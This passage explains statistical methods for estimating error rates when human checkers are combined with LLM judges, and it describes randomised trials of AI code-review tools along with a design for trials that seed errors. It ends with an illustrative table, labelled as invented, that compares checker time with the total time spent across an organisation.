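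Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human checks are needed. Let n\* be the number a person would need without AI, N the number of claims the AI judges, and R² the share of the variation in human judgements that the AI's judgements predict. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human checks:

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n\* − R²)

With R² at 0.70, 65 human checks combined with 2,000 AI judgements can replace 200 human checks. Adding more AI judgements helps less and less, and the number of human checks needed never falls below n\* × (1 − R²), which here is 200 × 0.30 = 60.

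A high R² is hard to reach when errors are rare. If 5% of claims are false, the AI reviewer in the earlier example, which caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones, has an R² of only about 0.20. By Kim's formula, the checker would still need 163 human checks instead of 200. The claim-by-claim check that Yang and colleagues ran on agents' reports had a miss rate of 13% and a false alarm rate of 2%. With those rates and the same 5% of claims false, R² is about 0.59, and 88 human checks would be enough.

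Kim also recommends checking more claims of the kinds that the AI judges badly. In Kim's comparisons, this reduced the number of human checks by at most 13%, and by barely 2% when the AI was only somewhat better at judging one kind than another. The formula needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, the team will plan too few human checks.

A related method corrects the AI's total using its error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978, which in terms of errors is

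share wrong = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

If a reviewer who flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones flags 13.5% of a batch, the corrected share of wrong claims is (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5%. With this method, the human-checked set can contain a different mix of right and wrong claims from the batch, provided that the reviewer's error rates are the same in both. A team could add extra wrong claims to the checked set to measure the miss rate more precisely. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference, by contrast, can give a biased answer when the two sets differ.

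Correcting an AI judge's estimates still takes a fair number of human checks. In one example, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and about 200 human labels are needed for an interval less than ten points wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections based on few labels can become unstable. If the claims people checked are unlike the ones the judge is used on, the correction can also add a bias that the paper's diagnostic checks would miss.

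Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a system's error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for this that keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a bad system at about 5%. The test estimates an AI judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set. It uses them to convert the limit on the system's error rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags, then lowers that second limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

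That allowance can cancel most of the benefit of adding AI judgements. Suppose the failure-rate limit is 25%, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers, and the team has 100 human labels and 10,000 AI judgements. Under Feng's formula, the system passes if its corrected failure rate is below 18.8%. With the human labels alone, the threshold would be about 17.9%, so the 10,000 AI judgements raise it by less than one percentage point. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 24.1%. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap between this ideal and every practical method they tested. Their test beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough.

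Ordinary margins of error also assume that the team decides in advance how many claims to check. A checker who looks at the result after each claim and stops when it looks good will tend to stop too early. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes confidence intervals that remain valid no matter when the checker stops. In its simulations, the intervals stayed valid even when the AI judges shared most of their errors or all failed on the same 8% of cases, because their validity comes from the random human checks. Bad judges only increased the number of checks needed.

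All these methods treat the person's judgement as correct, so a checker who misses 30% of errors will make the estimated error rate too low. They also give an error rate for the whole batch without identifying which claims are false. If the rate is too high, somebody still has to find the false claims.

### Testing whether a new procedure saves time

Companies have run randomised trials of AI tools in code review, mostly to measure time. One company tested a tool that suggests code changes in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers who could see the suggestions spent 5.5% longer looking at each change (p = 0.029). The suggestions were meant for the code's author, but reviewers apparently read them too. In another trial in late 2024, the company collapsed the suggestions for reviewers but not for authors, and review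 time no longer rose.

In another trial, with more than 200 engineers at the Indian company Tata 1mg, an AI review assistant shortened reviews. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes the assistant and reports that a pull request had previously waited 73 hours on average for a reviewer and then spent 82 hours in review. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives the reduction as 23% per pull request and 40% per line of code. These figures measure elapsed time, including time when nobody was working on the review, and a shorter review can also be a less careful one.

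The CSIRO experiment on passages and explanations came closer to measuring the review burden because it recorded both time and accuracy. Published trials that also measure the burden on other people are hard to find. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled and field studies of reviewing AI-written pull requests as future work, including research on which kinds of evidence help reviewers.

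A team can run its own trial on ordinary work:

1. Before anyone reads the reports, assign each one to the old or the new procedure at random, so that checkers can't save the easy ones for the new procedure.
2. Plant the same number and kinds of errors in both groups.
3. Record the checker's minutes, the seeded errors missed and the correct claims flagged.
4. For the next few months, record the time other people spend answering questions, clearing false alarms and repairing errors that got through.
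5. Compare the groups as assigned, even if some checkers abandoned the new procedure halfway.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Average per report | Old procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's minutes | 240 | 150 |
| Seeded errors missed | 20% | 35% |
| Correct claims flagged | 6 | 10 |
| Other people's minutes later | 60 | 170 |
| Total minutes | 300 | 320 |

The checker spends 38% less time, but the organisation as a whole spends 7% more time, and more errors get through. A team that recorded only the first row would adopt the new procedure.

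Before the trial, the team should decide how large an increase in the miss rate it would accept, because a small trial can't rule out a modest increase. With 100 seeded errors in each group and a miss rate of about 30% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points.

The margin of error is even wider if the errors are concentrated in a few reports, because a hard report or a tired checker affects the chance of catching every error in that report. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared versions of an AI code-review system on planted defects. One version found 18 out of 24 and another found 9 out of 24, a significant difference if the 24 results are independent (p = 0.019). But the results came from three runs on each of eight cases, and when Kwon allowed for that, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.109). A team planting 100 errors therefore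 learns more by putting two in each of 50 reports than ten in each of ten.
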